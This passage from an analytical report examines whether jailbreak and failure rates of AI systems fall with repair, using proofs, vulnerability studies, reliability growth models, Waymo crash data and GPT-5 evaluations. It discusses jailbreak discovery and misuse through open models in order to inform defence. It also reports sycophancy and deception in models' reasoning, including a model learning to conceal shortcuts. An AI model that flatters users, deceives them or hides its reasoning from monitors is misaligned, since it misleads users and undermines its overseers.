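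### Does a proof that jailbreaks exist say anything about rates?

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, offers a mathematical argument that no finite set of guardrails can stop every jailbreak. Vassilev works at NIST, the US government's standards institute, and a security journal published the paper in May 2026. The argument adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every true statement. In outline:

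1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because adding harmless words to one of them makes another.
2. There are only finitely many computer programs up to a given length *n*, and each outputs at most one prompt. So there are forbidden prompts that no program this short can output.
3. Suppose a checker could prove this about a particular prompt. A program could then search through all prompts and proofs until it found that prompt, and output it.
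4. The search program is itself shorter than *n* when *n* is large, because writing down a large number takes only a few digits. A short program would then output a prompt that no short program can output, which is a contradiction.

The checker therefore can't prove some true statements about forbidden prompts. Vassilev concludes that some prompts will get past any guardrails, but this conclusion needs a further argument. The unprovable statements are about the length of the shortest program that could produce a prompt, and a filter can block a prompt without determining that length. For example, a filter that refuses every prompt needs only one rule, and nobody can jailbreak it.

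A filter that blocks every request would be useless, so any general limit on what filters can do has to take harmless requests into account. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) does this for guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run, proving that no algorithm can block every program with a given kind of dangerous behaviour and allow all the others. A developer could still block all the dangerous programs by also blocking some harmless ones.

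Even if we accept Vassilev's conclusion, we can't infer the rate of misuse from it. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past system A, and one in a million billion gets past system B. Attackers who try a million random prompts a day would break A about once a day and B about once in 2.7 million years. The conclusion is true of both systems. It was also true before the latest repair and will be true after the next one, so we can't use it to determine whether the rate is rising or falling. In the model of open jailbreaks, it would mean only that there is always another jailbreak to discover.

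The proof is a reason not to treat security as a job that a developer can finish. According to NIST's summary, Vassilev advises developers to have in-house attackers search constantly for weaknesses, to update guardrails continuously, and to prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding new jailbreaks take more resources than attackers have. Testers can repeatedly measure the resources needed, so they can track progress even though the proof doesn't predict it.

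Fast repair also makes attacks less profitable. Suppose a criminal spends $10,000 to find a jailbreak that earns $1,000 a day. If the jailbreak works for 15 days, the criminal makes a $5,000 profit. If it works for two days, the criminal loses $8,000 and may stop looking for more, so a shorter repair time would also lower the discovery rate. But this would not discourage someone who needs only one answer, or a government that doesn't care about the cost.

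### Can repairs stop a sophisticated attacker?

The security researcher Rescorla (2026) argues in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* that preventing sophisticated users from misusing AI isn't practical. One reason is that filtering is hard, because people can phrase a request in endless ways and models respond unpredictably. Rescorla describes an ongoing arms race over models that companies run themselves and thinks jailbreaking won't become hard in the near future, if ever.

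The stronger part of the argument would hold even if developers won this race. A sophisticated attacker who can't jailbreak a company's model can switch to an open one, and people have already published versions of popular open models that no longer refuse harmful requests. In the mathematical model of unpatched jailbreaks, the repair time for a released open model is infinite, so the number of working attacks only grows. Rescorla concludes that policy should concentrate on limiting the harm from misuse.

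Repairs can still be valuable if open models are less useful to attackers. Rescorla puts the best Chinese models, which include the leading open ones, six months to a year behind the best closed ones. Attackers who switch to open models also have to supply their own computing power. For a task that only the newest closed models can do, fast repair could delay misuse by months. For fraud or fake images, which older open models handle well, fast repair would mostly deter people who don't know how to use those models or are unwilling to make the effort.

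Peng and colleagues expect fast repair of jailbreaks to work best if each failure does little harm, or if an attacker needs many exchanges with a jailbroken model. If a fraudster needs 30 days of access to run a scheme, a repair after two days prevents most of the harm, but the same repair comes too late if one answer is enough to cause a disaster. In that case, the developer needs to prevent the first success, and the average number of open jailbreaks is a poor measure of the risk.

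Rescorla's position is therefore compatible with repairing flaws quickly, as long as nobody expects repairs to stop the most capable attackers. The benefit against less capable attackers depends on how many would give up rather than find another way. That number is hard to measure because misuse may move to other products.

### Do security holes run out?

If fixing jailbreaks left fewer to find, attackers would discover them less often even if they tried just as hard. Researchers have debated for more than twenty years whether this happens with vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

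An earlier paper by Rescorla, *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, gave a doubtful answer. Rescorla checked whether people found fewer vulnerabilities in four operating systems as the software aged. Each system had between 39 and 111 known vulnerabilities. None showed a clear decline, and the data were compatible with a constant rate of discovery. With so few vulnerabilities, though, the tests could easily have missed a moderate decline.

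Rescorla also pointed out that announcing a flaw has a cost. Attackers learn about it at once, while many users take months to install the fix. If nobody announces it, there is no harm unless an attacker finds it independently. Even if every rediscovery is by an attacker, announcing the flaw reduces the expected harm only if:

chance of rediscovery × (private harm + public harm) > public harm

Private harm is the damage attackers do while only they know about a flaw, and public harm is the damage they do after it is announced. If public harm is four times private harm, a defender who finds a flaw reduces expected harm by announcing it only if the chance that an attacker would also find it is above 80%. When a system has very many flaws, an attacker is unlikely to find the same one, so repairing it achieves little.

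The case for repair is stronger for jailbreaks of a company's own model, because the company can update the filter for everyone at once and doesn't have to publish the attack. If public harm is only a tenth of private harm, repair is worthwhile when the chance of rediscovery is above 9%. But a repair that blocks only one jailbreak may not meet even that threshold, because FAR.AI's random search suggests that its building blocks can form more than six million universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5. Blocking them one by one would be pointless, so it matters that Peng and colleagues trained their filter on variants of each example.

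Rescorla's results prompted Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), to study OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security. They traced 140 vulnerabilities from a period of seven and a half years to the versions that introduced them, and found that 87 were already present in the first version studied. Developers fixed 51 of these 87 in the first three years and 21 in the last three, a fall of 59%. This is good evidence that the supply of old flaws was shrinking, although the researchers had no measure of how hard people were looking for them.

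Old flaws in OpenBSD had a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years, so their number shrank slowly, and new code kept adding more flaws. Including the newer vulnerabilities, the number fixed fell by only 33%, from 67 in the first three years to 45 in the last three. AI developers replace their models much more often than OpenBSD replaced its code, so repairs to one model have less time to add up.

Later data seemed to confirm the decline. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the study of OpenBSD to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox web browser. They concluded that both had become less vulnerable over time.

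Then AI found hundreds of flaws that people had missed. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the Firefox team fixed 22 security bugs found with Claude Opus 4.6, followed by 271 found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. One of the bugs described in Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) was 20 years old, so it was present throughout the period Shi and colleagues studied. The earlier decline may have been real, but it covered only the flaws that people could find with the methods of the time. Likewise, a fall in newly reported jailbreaks could mean that few are left, or only that current methods have found most of what they can find.

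The surge isn't limited to Firefox. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) forecasts the number of new entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws. AI tools account for much of the unexpected rise, although some of it comes from adding old records. The work of patching flaws that attackers are using, or probably will use soon, has stayed about the same. This suggests that attacks have not yet risen as much as discoveries, but the new flaws aren't all trivial. Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, reports an analysis by the company that found flaws discovered by AI are more likely to let attackers run their own code on someone else's computer.

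Mozilla expects defenders to benefit as AI makes software flaws easier to find. Defenders were at a disadvantage when finding a flaw took months of expert work, because they had to find every flaw and an attacker needed only one. If AI can easily find nearly all of them, defenders can fix them before attackers use them. Rescorla instead judges in a 2026 paper that attackers have the advantage and may keep it for some time. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group, a non-profit that works on web security, writes in *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026) that nobody knows which side will gain more.

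Heldt and colleagues found that whether AI is better at attacking or repairing software depends on the system. On the same 209 known vulnerabilities, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 201 attacks and 178 repairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 167 attacks and 120 repairs. GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly better at repair, with 175 repairs and 161 attacks, though that difference could be due to chance. Mozilla's optimism also depends on having enough people to check and release the fixes. A large browser company can handle hundreds of fixes in one release, but many smaller projects can't.

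AI may also make it more likely that different people will find the same flaw, which would weaken Rescorla's original objection to finding flaws. Stenberg reports that curl now receives duplicate reports because several people run the same tools. If attackers use those tools too, each repair is more likely to remove a flaw they would have found.

The overlap between the jailbreaks that different teams find can give a rough estimate of how many remain. Suppose two teams search the same model independently, each finds 20 jailbreaks, and 10 are on both lists. Each team has found half of the other's jailbreaks, which suggests that each has found about half of all the jailbreaks. The total would then be about 40, with 10 still unknown. If only two were on both lists, the estimated total would be 200. Teams with similar tools tend to find the same jailbreaks, so the true number is probably higher,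 and an attacker with a different method may find jailbreaks that neither team could.

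## How can the effect of fixing faults be modelled?

Comparing the jailbreaks that two teams find gives a rough estimate of how many remain at that time. For unintended failures, engineers can also use the timing of the failures to estimate how many faults remain. When an ordinary program fails, someone can usually trace the failure to a fault in the code and remove it, so the program fails less often. If the gaps between failures keep getting longer, few faults are probably left.

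A reliability growth model represents the effect of fixing faults as a curve that engineers can fit to past failures and extend into the future. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (Mičko, Chren and Rossi, 2022) dates these models to the 1970s, when Jelinski and Moranda proposed one for software testing.

### One repair at a time

Yim (2025), in *Evaluation of a Foundational Model and Stochastic Models*, lists the assumptions of the Jelinski–Moranda model. In plain words, they are:

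- The program starts with a fixed number of faults, *N*.
- Every fault is equally likely to cause a failure, and the failures are independent.
- Engineers remove a fault as soon as it causes a failure, without adding new ones.
- Testers use the program in the same way as its real users.

If each fault causes φ failures a week on average, the failure rate before the *i*-th failure is:

rate = φ × (*N* − (*i* − 1))

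With 100 faults and φ = 0.05, the program fails five times a week at first. Each repair lowers the rate by 0.05, so after 50 repairs it fails 2.5 times a week. When only one fault is left, the next failure takes 20 weeks on average.

Many later models treat failures as a Poisson process, like the discoveries of jailbreaks in the previous section, but with a rate that can change over time. The expected number of failures in any period is the area under the rate curve for that period, and the actual number typically differs from it by about the square root of the expected number.

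The Goel–Okumoto model is a Poisson process in which the failure rate is proportional to the expected number of faults left. If *a* is the expected number of faults at the start and *b* is the failure rate of each fault, then:

expected failures by time *t* = *a*(1 − *e*^(−*bt*))

failure rate at time *t* = *ab* × *e*^(−*bt*)

With *a* = 100 and *b* = 0.05 a week, the failure rate starts at 5 a week and halves about every 14 weeks, falling to about 1.4 a week at week 26 and 0.4 a week at week 52. By then about 93 of the 100 expected failures have happened. This rate falls smoothly, while Jelinski and Moranda's drops only at each repair. *The Use of Cuckoo Search in Estimating the Parameters* (2013) points out that Goel and Okumoto also differ in treating the number of faults as random instead of fixed.

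Analysts usually fit the model by choosing the values of *a* and *b* that make the observed failures most probable. Early estimates can be very poor. After four weeks, a program with 100 faults and *b* = 0.05 will have failed about 18 times, and a program with 200 faults that each cause failures half as often will have failed about 19 times. These counts typically vary by about four by chance, so nobody could tell the programs apart, although one has about 82 faults left and the other about 181.

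### Faults of very different sizes

In real software, some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Zhao calculates that removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The number of faults a developer fixes may therefore be a poor measure of how much a product has improved.

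Frequent faults also tend to show up first, so early repairs lower the failure rate more than later ones. The power-law model allows for this:

expected failures by time *t* = *αt^β*

failure rate at time *t* = *αβt*^(*β* − 1)

The rate falls if *β* is less than 1, stays constant if *β* is 1 and rises if *β* is greater than 1. In this model, the expected number of failures grows without limit, whereas in the Goel–Okumoto model it can't exceed *a*.

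This difference matters little within the period the data cover, but a great deal in a forecast. With *α* ≈ 23.4 and *β* ≈ 0.35, the power law gives the same expected totals as the Goel–Okumoto example at weeks 26 and 52. In the second year, however, the Goel–Okumoto model predicts 7 failures and the power law predicts 25. By the end of that year, the power law's failure rate is 14 times the Goel–Okumoto model's.

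### The Laplace test

Before fitting any of these curves, it makes sense to check whether the failure rate is changing at all. Mičko and colleagues describe this as a standard step and warn that growth models may give unreasonable results if failures are not becoming less frequent. The usual check is the Laplace test. For *n* failures over a period of length *T*, it calculates:

*U* = (mean failure time − *T*/2) / (*T* / √(12*n*))

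If the rate is constant, failures are equally likely at any time, so their mean time should be close to the middle of the period. The denominator is how far the mean typically falls from the middle by chance. A *U* below −1.96 is good evidence that the rate is falling, and a *U* above 1.96 that it is rising. If the rate is constant, *U* will be outside these limits only about 5% of the time.

Suppose a system fails 12 times in 52 weeks, at week 17 on average. The midpoint is week 26 and the denominator is 4.3 weeks, so *U* is about −2.1, which suggests that the failure rate is falling. With only three failures, the mean failure time would have to be before about week 9 to give equally clear evidence. This is one reason to prefer a single average failure rate when failures are rare.

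If use is changing, time in this formula should be counted in amount of use instead of weeks. Otherwise, a product that is becoming more popular will seem to be getting worse. The test can also miss a rate that falls and then rises again, because the early and late failures balance out.

### A limit that needs no failure data

The forecasts of growth models depend heavily on the shape of the curve. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, avoid choosing a shape by calculating the worst failure rate that a given number of faults could leave behind. Consider a single fault that causes λ failures a week until someone removes it:

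1. The chance that it has caused no failure by time *T*, and is therefore still in the program, is *e*^(−λ*T*).
2. Its expected contribution to the failure rate at time *T* is λ*e*^(−λ*T*).
3. This is small when λ is small, because the fault rarely causes a failure. It is also small when λ is large, because someone has almost certainly found the fault already.
4. The worst case is in between. The derivative with respect to λ is (1 − λ*T*)*e*^(−λ*T*), which is zero when λ = 1/*T*.
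5. In that case, the fault contributes 1/(*eT*), so *N* faults together contribute at most *N*/(*eT*), where *e* is about 2.718.

With 100 faults, the limit after 52 weeks is about 0.7 failures a week. The failure rate in the Goel–Okumoto example is 0.37 a week by then. It equals the limit only in week 20, when 1/*T* is 0.05, the failure rate of each fault in the example.

The derivation assumes that removing one fault doesn't change how often the others cause failures, that the pattern of use stays the same, and that engineers notice and correct every fault the first time it causes a failure. It also requires an estimate of *N*. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) notes that the limit is invalid if engineers find more faults than they estimated.

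Bishop and Bloomfield argue that some violations of the model's assumptions matter less in the long run. If people start to use a program in a new way, the failure rate can jump above the limit, but it falls again as the new use exposes the remaining faults. A faulty repair is similar to a new fault introduced on the day of the repair. Slow diagnosis has a lasting effect, because if a fault causes *d* failures before someone corrects it, the limit becomes *Nd*/(*eT*), which is *d* times higher.

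The last point matters for AI products because developers never hear about most failures. Suppose a product has 1,000 faults and has completed ten million tasks. If the developer notices and fixes every fault at its first failure, the limit on the failure rate is about 4 per 100,000 tasks. If users report only one failure in 100, the limit is about 370 per 100,000.

Bishop and Bloomfield checked the limit against test data from an earlier experiment with three versions of a program, which contained 31 faults in total. Most of the times to the next failure were longer than the limit required, but they used the number of faults that testing had found, which a developer would not know in advance. The limit can also be too pessimistic. It is about four times the true rate if the failure rates of the faults are spread evenly over five orders of magnitude. In a later paper, *Using a Log-normal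 Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, they derived a less pessimistic limit by assuming that the faults' failure rates follow a log-normal distribution.

### Can anyone remove a fault from a neural network?

Some failures of AI products come from ordinary code, such as a tool that converts dates incorrectly. An engineer can correct the code, and these models of fault fixing suit such repairs well. A fault is much harder to define when the AI model itself gives a wrong answer, because there is no single line to correct and the same weights help to produce millions of other answers.

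Even counting faults is difficult. Zhao cites an experiment in which the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. If a model answers a question correctly in one format and incorrectly in another, this could count as one fault or thousands, depending on how finely one divides the possible prompts. Bishop and Bloomfield consider the extreme case, in which a program has infinitely many faults that are each infinitely small. Testing and repair would then never lower the failure rate, because each repair would remove a negligible part of it.

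Developers retrain a model to improve many answers at once. This can fix far more than the failure that prompted it, but it can also damage answers that used to be correct. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, suggest treating retraining as a repair, along with changes of policy and tighter controls on what a system may do. But growth models are built for repairs that remove one fault and leave everything else unchanged, so the old estimate of the number of faults may no longer be valid after retraining.

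If each repair adds *r* new faults on average, of the same size as the old ones, the exponent in the Goel–Okumoto rate becomes −*b*(1 − *r*)*t*. If one repair in five adds a fault, the failure rate in the example is about 0.6 a week after a year instead of 0.4. If every repair adds a fault, the rate stays at 5 a week however many repairs the engineers make.

If developers also add one fault a week with new features, the failure rate eventually levels off at one failure a week, because faults then cause failures as fast as new ones arrive. Ordinary software has this problem too. Mičko and colleagues point out that programmers now often add code throughout testing, which the original models did not allow for.

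Changes in how a system is used are a further difficulty. Hong and colleagues say that the performance of AI depends more on its operating environment than the performance of traditional software does.

### A failure rate with a floor

Some errors may be impossible to remove. A speech recogniser can't identify a word that a passing lorry drowned out, however many times its developers retrain it. Hong and colleagues therefore question the usual assumption that software approaches perfect reliability with enough testing. They describe a remedy that Bastani and Chen proposed in 1990, which adds together two independent Poisson processes. One has a failure rate that declines as engineers remove faults, and the other has a rate that never changes. With a Goel–Okumoto curve for the first process and a constant *c* for the second, the total rate is:

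failure rate at time *t* = *ab* × *e*^(−*bt*) + *c*

Suppose there are 90 removable faults, *b* is still 0.05 and *c* is 0.5 a week. The program again starts with 5 failures a week, but its failure rate cannot fall below 0.5. The table compares its failures per week with those in the earlier examples.

| Week | Goel–Okumoto | Power law | With a floor of 0.5 | Worst-case limit for 100 faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
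| 26 | 1.36 | 0.97 | 1.73 | 1.41 |
| 52 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 104 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The rate with a floor is above the worst-case limit in every row, which is possible because the limit applies only to faults that someone removes. The limit therefore isn't safe to use for a system with irreducible errors. The power law also exceeds the limit by week 104, because it has no fixed number of faults.

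It takes a long time to find out whether the failure rate has a floor. By week 26, the expected number of failures is 73 without a floor and 78 with one, and either count can vary by about nine by chance. The difference becomes obvious in the second year, when the expected number is 7 without a floor and 32 with one. A developer who forecasts from the first six months could therefore promise a failure rate that the system will never reach.

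The floor takes even longer to show in the cumulative average (all failures so far divided by all time so far). *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, describes hardware whose early failures die out, leaving a constant failure rate. The cumulative average approaches that rate only slowly. In the example with a floor, it is still 1.4 failures a week after two years, although the current rate is about 0.5.

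A floor in the failure rate can also come from new faults that arrive as fast as engineers remove the old ones. The formula looks the same, but what the developer should do depends heavily on the cause. The developer can test for new faults by pausing new features while continuing repairs. If the failure rate then falls, new faults were responsible for at least part of the floor. If it doesn't, the remaining errors may need a better model or a person to check the results.

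### Seven years of outages

Growth models usually fit defect counts from ordinary software well. Mičko and colleagues fitted nine of them to almost 384,000 defects in 88 open-source projects. The average R², the share of variation that a model accounts for, was 0.935 for Goel–Okumoto and ranged from 0.896 to 0.979 across the nine models. These values are less impressive than they look because the counts were cumulative and could only rise, and a smooth rising curve will usually be close to such data. A good fit also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Mičko and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the Weibull model, a more flexible version of Goel–Okumoto, had the best fit but made the worst predictions.

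Yim studied seven years of outages at machine learning services with billions of users. Outages became much less common, particularly after the first 40 months, though the monthly count sometimes rose. Yim tried to fit 56 standard probability distributions to the cumulative counts, and the two that fitted best both had two parameters. Yim concludes that one-parameter growth models are too simple for constantly updated software, because new defects keep appearing.

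That explanation is plausible, but the analysis doesn't test it directly. Yim fitted general-purpose distributions instead of the growth models, and the Goel–Okumoto model already has two parameters. The test on monthly data was also weak, because even a uniform distribution, which corresponds to a constant rate of outages, passed it easily.

Fixing the AI model would probably have prevented few of the outages. In the last three years, Yim attributed 18.6% of outages to experiments, 11.3% to data and 9.0% to migrations, but only 2.9% to machine learning. More than half had no classified cause, so the true share for machine learning could be higher. A separate curve for each cause would still be more informative than one for the total, because a fall in data problems could hide a rise in model errors.

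Yim forecast the monthly counts without modelling faults. Over six years, TimesFM, an AI model trained on many kinds of time series, had an average error only 1.3% smaller than that of a six-month moving average. In the last two years, when outages varied less, the lowest error TimesFM achieved was about 15% larger than that of a moving average. When a failure rate is fairly stable, a recent average can forecast it as well as a complicated model.

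### When human drivers take over

Driverless cars provide better data because companies that test them in California have to report their mileage and disengagements. A disengagement happens when the car or its backup driver decides that a person should take control. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) fitted growth models to four companies' reports from December 2017 to November 2019. They multiplied the disengagement rate per mile by the miles driven, so that more driving doesn't look like lower reliability.

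One study compared three standard growth curves with a spline, a flexible curve made of several joined pieces. It scored them by AIC, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters, so a lower score is better. For Waymo, the three standard curves scored within one point of each other, too close to choose between them, and the spline scored more than 13 points better. For Pony AI, the spline scored 19 points better than the best standard curve, and none of the standard curves followed the observed counts closely.

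The curves suggested that disengagements per mile fell at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and stayed the same at Zoox. Pony AI's rate seemed to fall about a hundredfold, from 10 per 1,000 miles to 0.1. But all of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little, so the starting rate is highly uncertain.

Pan and colleagues analysed the same period again, using data from a public repository that *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes. They used a simpler model in which the rate changes by the same percentage every month. They also allowed for overdispersion, which means that counts vary more than in a Poisson process, where the variance equals the mean. The variance of Waymo's monthly counts was about twice the mean and that of Pony AI's about three times, perhaps because cars changed routes or failures came in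 clusters. The ranges in the table are based on Pan and colleagues' standard errors.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Monthly change in rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% |

Cruise and Pony AI clearly improved by this measure. Waymo's improvement could be due to chance. Extended over 24 months, its range runs from a fall of 72% to a rise of 28%. Without the correction for overdispersion, the improvement would have looked almost statistically significant.

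The data are therefore good enough to detect a large improvement, but not to establish the shape of the curve, which makes long forecasts unreliable. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) similarly reports that the results of growth models for Waymo's disengagements depend on which model the analyst chooses. A fall in disengagements doesn't prove that repairs worked, because backup drivers may have become more willing to let the car continue, or companies may have tested on easier roads. Disengagements aren't crashes either, and a car can do something dangerous without anyone taking over.

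Pan and colleagues describe an experiment that comes closer to repairing an AI model. Faddi and colleagues (2025) attacked an image classifier with slightly altered pictures, retrained it and counted its mistakes. Growth models tracked defect discovery better when they included details such as attack strength and learning rate. The classifier's accuracy sometimes fell during retraining before it recovered, and a model that allows only improvement would miss those drops.

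### Language models under a stated pattern of use

For language models, the first step is to measure the failure rate of one version properly. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo et al., 2025) proposes a method called HIP-LLM, which defines reliability as the probability that a model completes a given number of future tasks without failure, under a stated operational profile. The profile lists the kinds of task people bring and how common each is.

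A model's failure rate depends on the mix of tasks it is given. Zhao summarises a test in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 90% of a user's tasks resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second, the model fails on about 13% of them, and its chance of completing ten independent tasks without a failure is about 26%. If the tasks are evenly divided between the two sets, the failure rate rises to 27% and the chance of completing all ten falls to 4%. The model is the same in both cases, so a change in its users could look like a failed repair.

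HIP-LLM groups tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. It uses results from one subdomain to inform its estimates for others in the same domain, which helps when some subdomains have few tests. It then weights the results by the operational profile.

HIP-LLM is Bayesian, so it combines the test results with a prior belief about the failure rate. Because people may disagree about that belief, it uses a set of priors and reports the range of answers. In a much simpler version of this idea, suppose the prior counts as ten extra tests with between zero and two failures. If a model then fails 2 of 20 real tests, the estimated failure rate is between 6.7% and 13.3%. If it fails 200 of 2,000, the choice of prior hardly matters, because the range shrinks to between 9.95% and 10.05%.

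HIP-LLM assumes that every task is independent and starts in a new session. This is reasonable for single questions, but not for long conversations or agents, where an early mistake can affect everything later. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (2026) addresses this problem with a hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states that nobody can observe directly.

HIP-LLM estimates the reliability of a fixed version and doesn't predict the effect of future repairs, so it isn't a growth model either. A developer could measure progress by applying it separately to each new version, with the same operational profile.

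Pan and colleagues think that growth models could also work for AI agents, but say that the necessary data are still missing. Someone would have to record each failure along with the number of tasks or tool calls, the system version and any repair. Analysts could then estimate the failure rate separately before and after each update, instead of assuming that every update is an improvement.

Frequent updates make it difficult to compare failure rates between versions. Suppose an update halves an agent's failure rate from 10 to 5 per 100,000 tasks. If the developer observes 100,000 tasks with each version, the expected counts are only 10 and 5 failures. Even if the update had no effect, the new version would have 5 or fewer of the 15 failures about 15% of the time. With a million tasks for each version, the expected counts would be 100 and 50, a difference that chance would be very unlikely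 to produce. A developer who releases a new version every week may replace each one before observing enough tasks to tell whether it was better than the last.

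## Have the failure rates of AI systems fallen in use?

Few AI systems have public records of both their failures and their use. Driverless taxis are the main exception, because their use is easy to measure in miles. Most figures for chatbots and agents come from developers, and the figures for agents come mainly from simulations.

### Driverless taxis

Waymo reports that its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers would have had 3.77 per million miles on similar streets in the same cities, so its own rate is 82% lower.

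An independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, also found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed much less often than human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read reports of crashes from 2021 to 2024 and counted those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

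Both figures are averages over several years, so they show that the rate is low but not whether it has fallen. Teoh and colleagues also give yearly rates. Waymo's rate fell by 33%, from 1.75 crashes per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. There were only 16 crashes in 2023 and 47 in 2024, so the true change could range from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 20%. Injury crashes fell more steeply, from 0.66 to 0.20 per million miles. That drop is less likely to be due to chance, but it is based on six crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024.

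As Waymo expanded, San Francisco's share of its miles rose from about 27% to 34%, and Los Angeles's from 2% to 13%. Its cars crashed more often in San Francisco than in Phoenix. With the 2023 mix of cities, the 2024 rate would have been about 1.08, so the expansion made the improvement look slightly smaller. The recorded rate for human drivers also changed, falling by 25% in San Francisco and rising by 22% in Phoenix. Those rates come from many thousands of crashes, so chance can't explain the changes. If traffic conditions caused them, those conditions probably affected Waymo too.

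The only source for more recent trends is Waymo's own totals, which count from the start of its driverless service and so respond slowly to change. Subtracting the totals through the end of 2025 from those through June 2026 gives a separate rate for the first half of 2026. The crash counts in the table are calculated from the published rates and mileages.

| City | Injury crashes to end of 2025 | Per million miles | Injury crashes, January–June 2026 | Per million miles |
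|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 40 | 0.58 | 12 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 41 | 0.77 | 14 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 34 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 7 | 0.65 | 4 | 0.39 |
| All four | 122 | 0.71 | 54 | 0.59 |

The table leaves out Atlanta, which Waymo (2026) analysed for the first time in June. The rate fell in all four other cities, and by 18% overall. Chance could explain this, since the 95% range runs from a fall of about 40% to a rise of about 13%. But Teoh and colleagues, using a different method, also found a fall in an earlier period, so some improvement is likely, though its size is very uncertain.

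Teoh and colleagues' figures and Waymo's don't belong in one series. Teoh and colleagues count 0.28 injury crashes per million miles up to 2024, and Waymo counts 0.71 up to 2025, so combining them would make injury crashes appear to have more than doubled. Much of the gap is probably because Waymo counts any reported injury, while Teoh and colleagues leave out minor cases, such as people who complained of pain but left the scene.

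Waymo also changed its definition of an injury crash in October 2024, when it began to include injuries of unknown severity, which could only raise the rate (Waymo, 2025). In June 2025, US regulators stopped requiring reports of many crashes with less than $1,000 of damage, so counts of minor crashes before and after that date aren't comparable. Neither change affects the table, because both sets of totals use the newer definition and companies must still report every injury crash.

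All these rates exclude freeways, which Waymo's cars now use. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a freeway crash in which a pickup truck fell more than 15 feet after an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison. If it later included those miles, the average rate could fall simply because freeways have fewer crashes per mile.

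As that crash shows, a crash rate isn't quite a failure rate. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was or may have been the main cause of only 10 of the 64 crashes, or about 0.2 per million miles. Even a perfect driver would be in some of the others, so the crash rate has a floor above zero, as the failure rate does in some reliability growth models. If Waymo halved the number of crashes it causes, the total would fall by only about 8%.

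There is much less evidence about other companies, because Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) combines test mileage from California with a public database of incidents. It finds an average of 1.67 incidents per million miles from December 2020 to November 2024, with a downward trend of 0.023 a month, or about 1.1 over the four years, but a trend this strong would appear by chance 27% of the time. The data include only about 39 incidents, and some of them happened outside California, where the mileage wasn't counted.

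### Errors and flattery in ChatGPT

Chatbot developers can make fairer comparisons by giving two models to similar users at the same time. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports such a test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. In a random sample of replies from early tests with real users, GPT-5's main model was sycophantic 69% less often than the latest version of GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less often among paying users.

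OpenAI also compared factual errors on prompts representative of ChatGPT's real traffic, with web search turned on. GPT-4o made at least one major error in 20.6% of its replies, and GPT-5 in 11.6%. Among models that reason before they answer, the rate was 22.0% for o3 and 4.8% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

The judge was another language model, which agreed with people on 75% of the claims they both checked, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If 3 percentage points of each figure for the reasoning models were false alarms, the true rates would be 19.0% and 1.8%, and the relative fall would be 91% instead of 78%. The fall would be smaller if GPT-5's mistakes were more convincing and the judge missed more of them.

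The same system card reports that signs of deception in the models' written reasoning fell from 4.8% of replies for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5. This is weaker evidence because a model can also learn to reveal less in its reasoning, as happened in Google's training run with the misplaced penalty for shortcuts.

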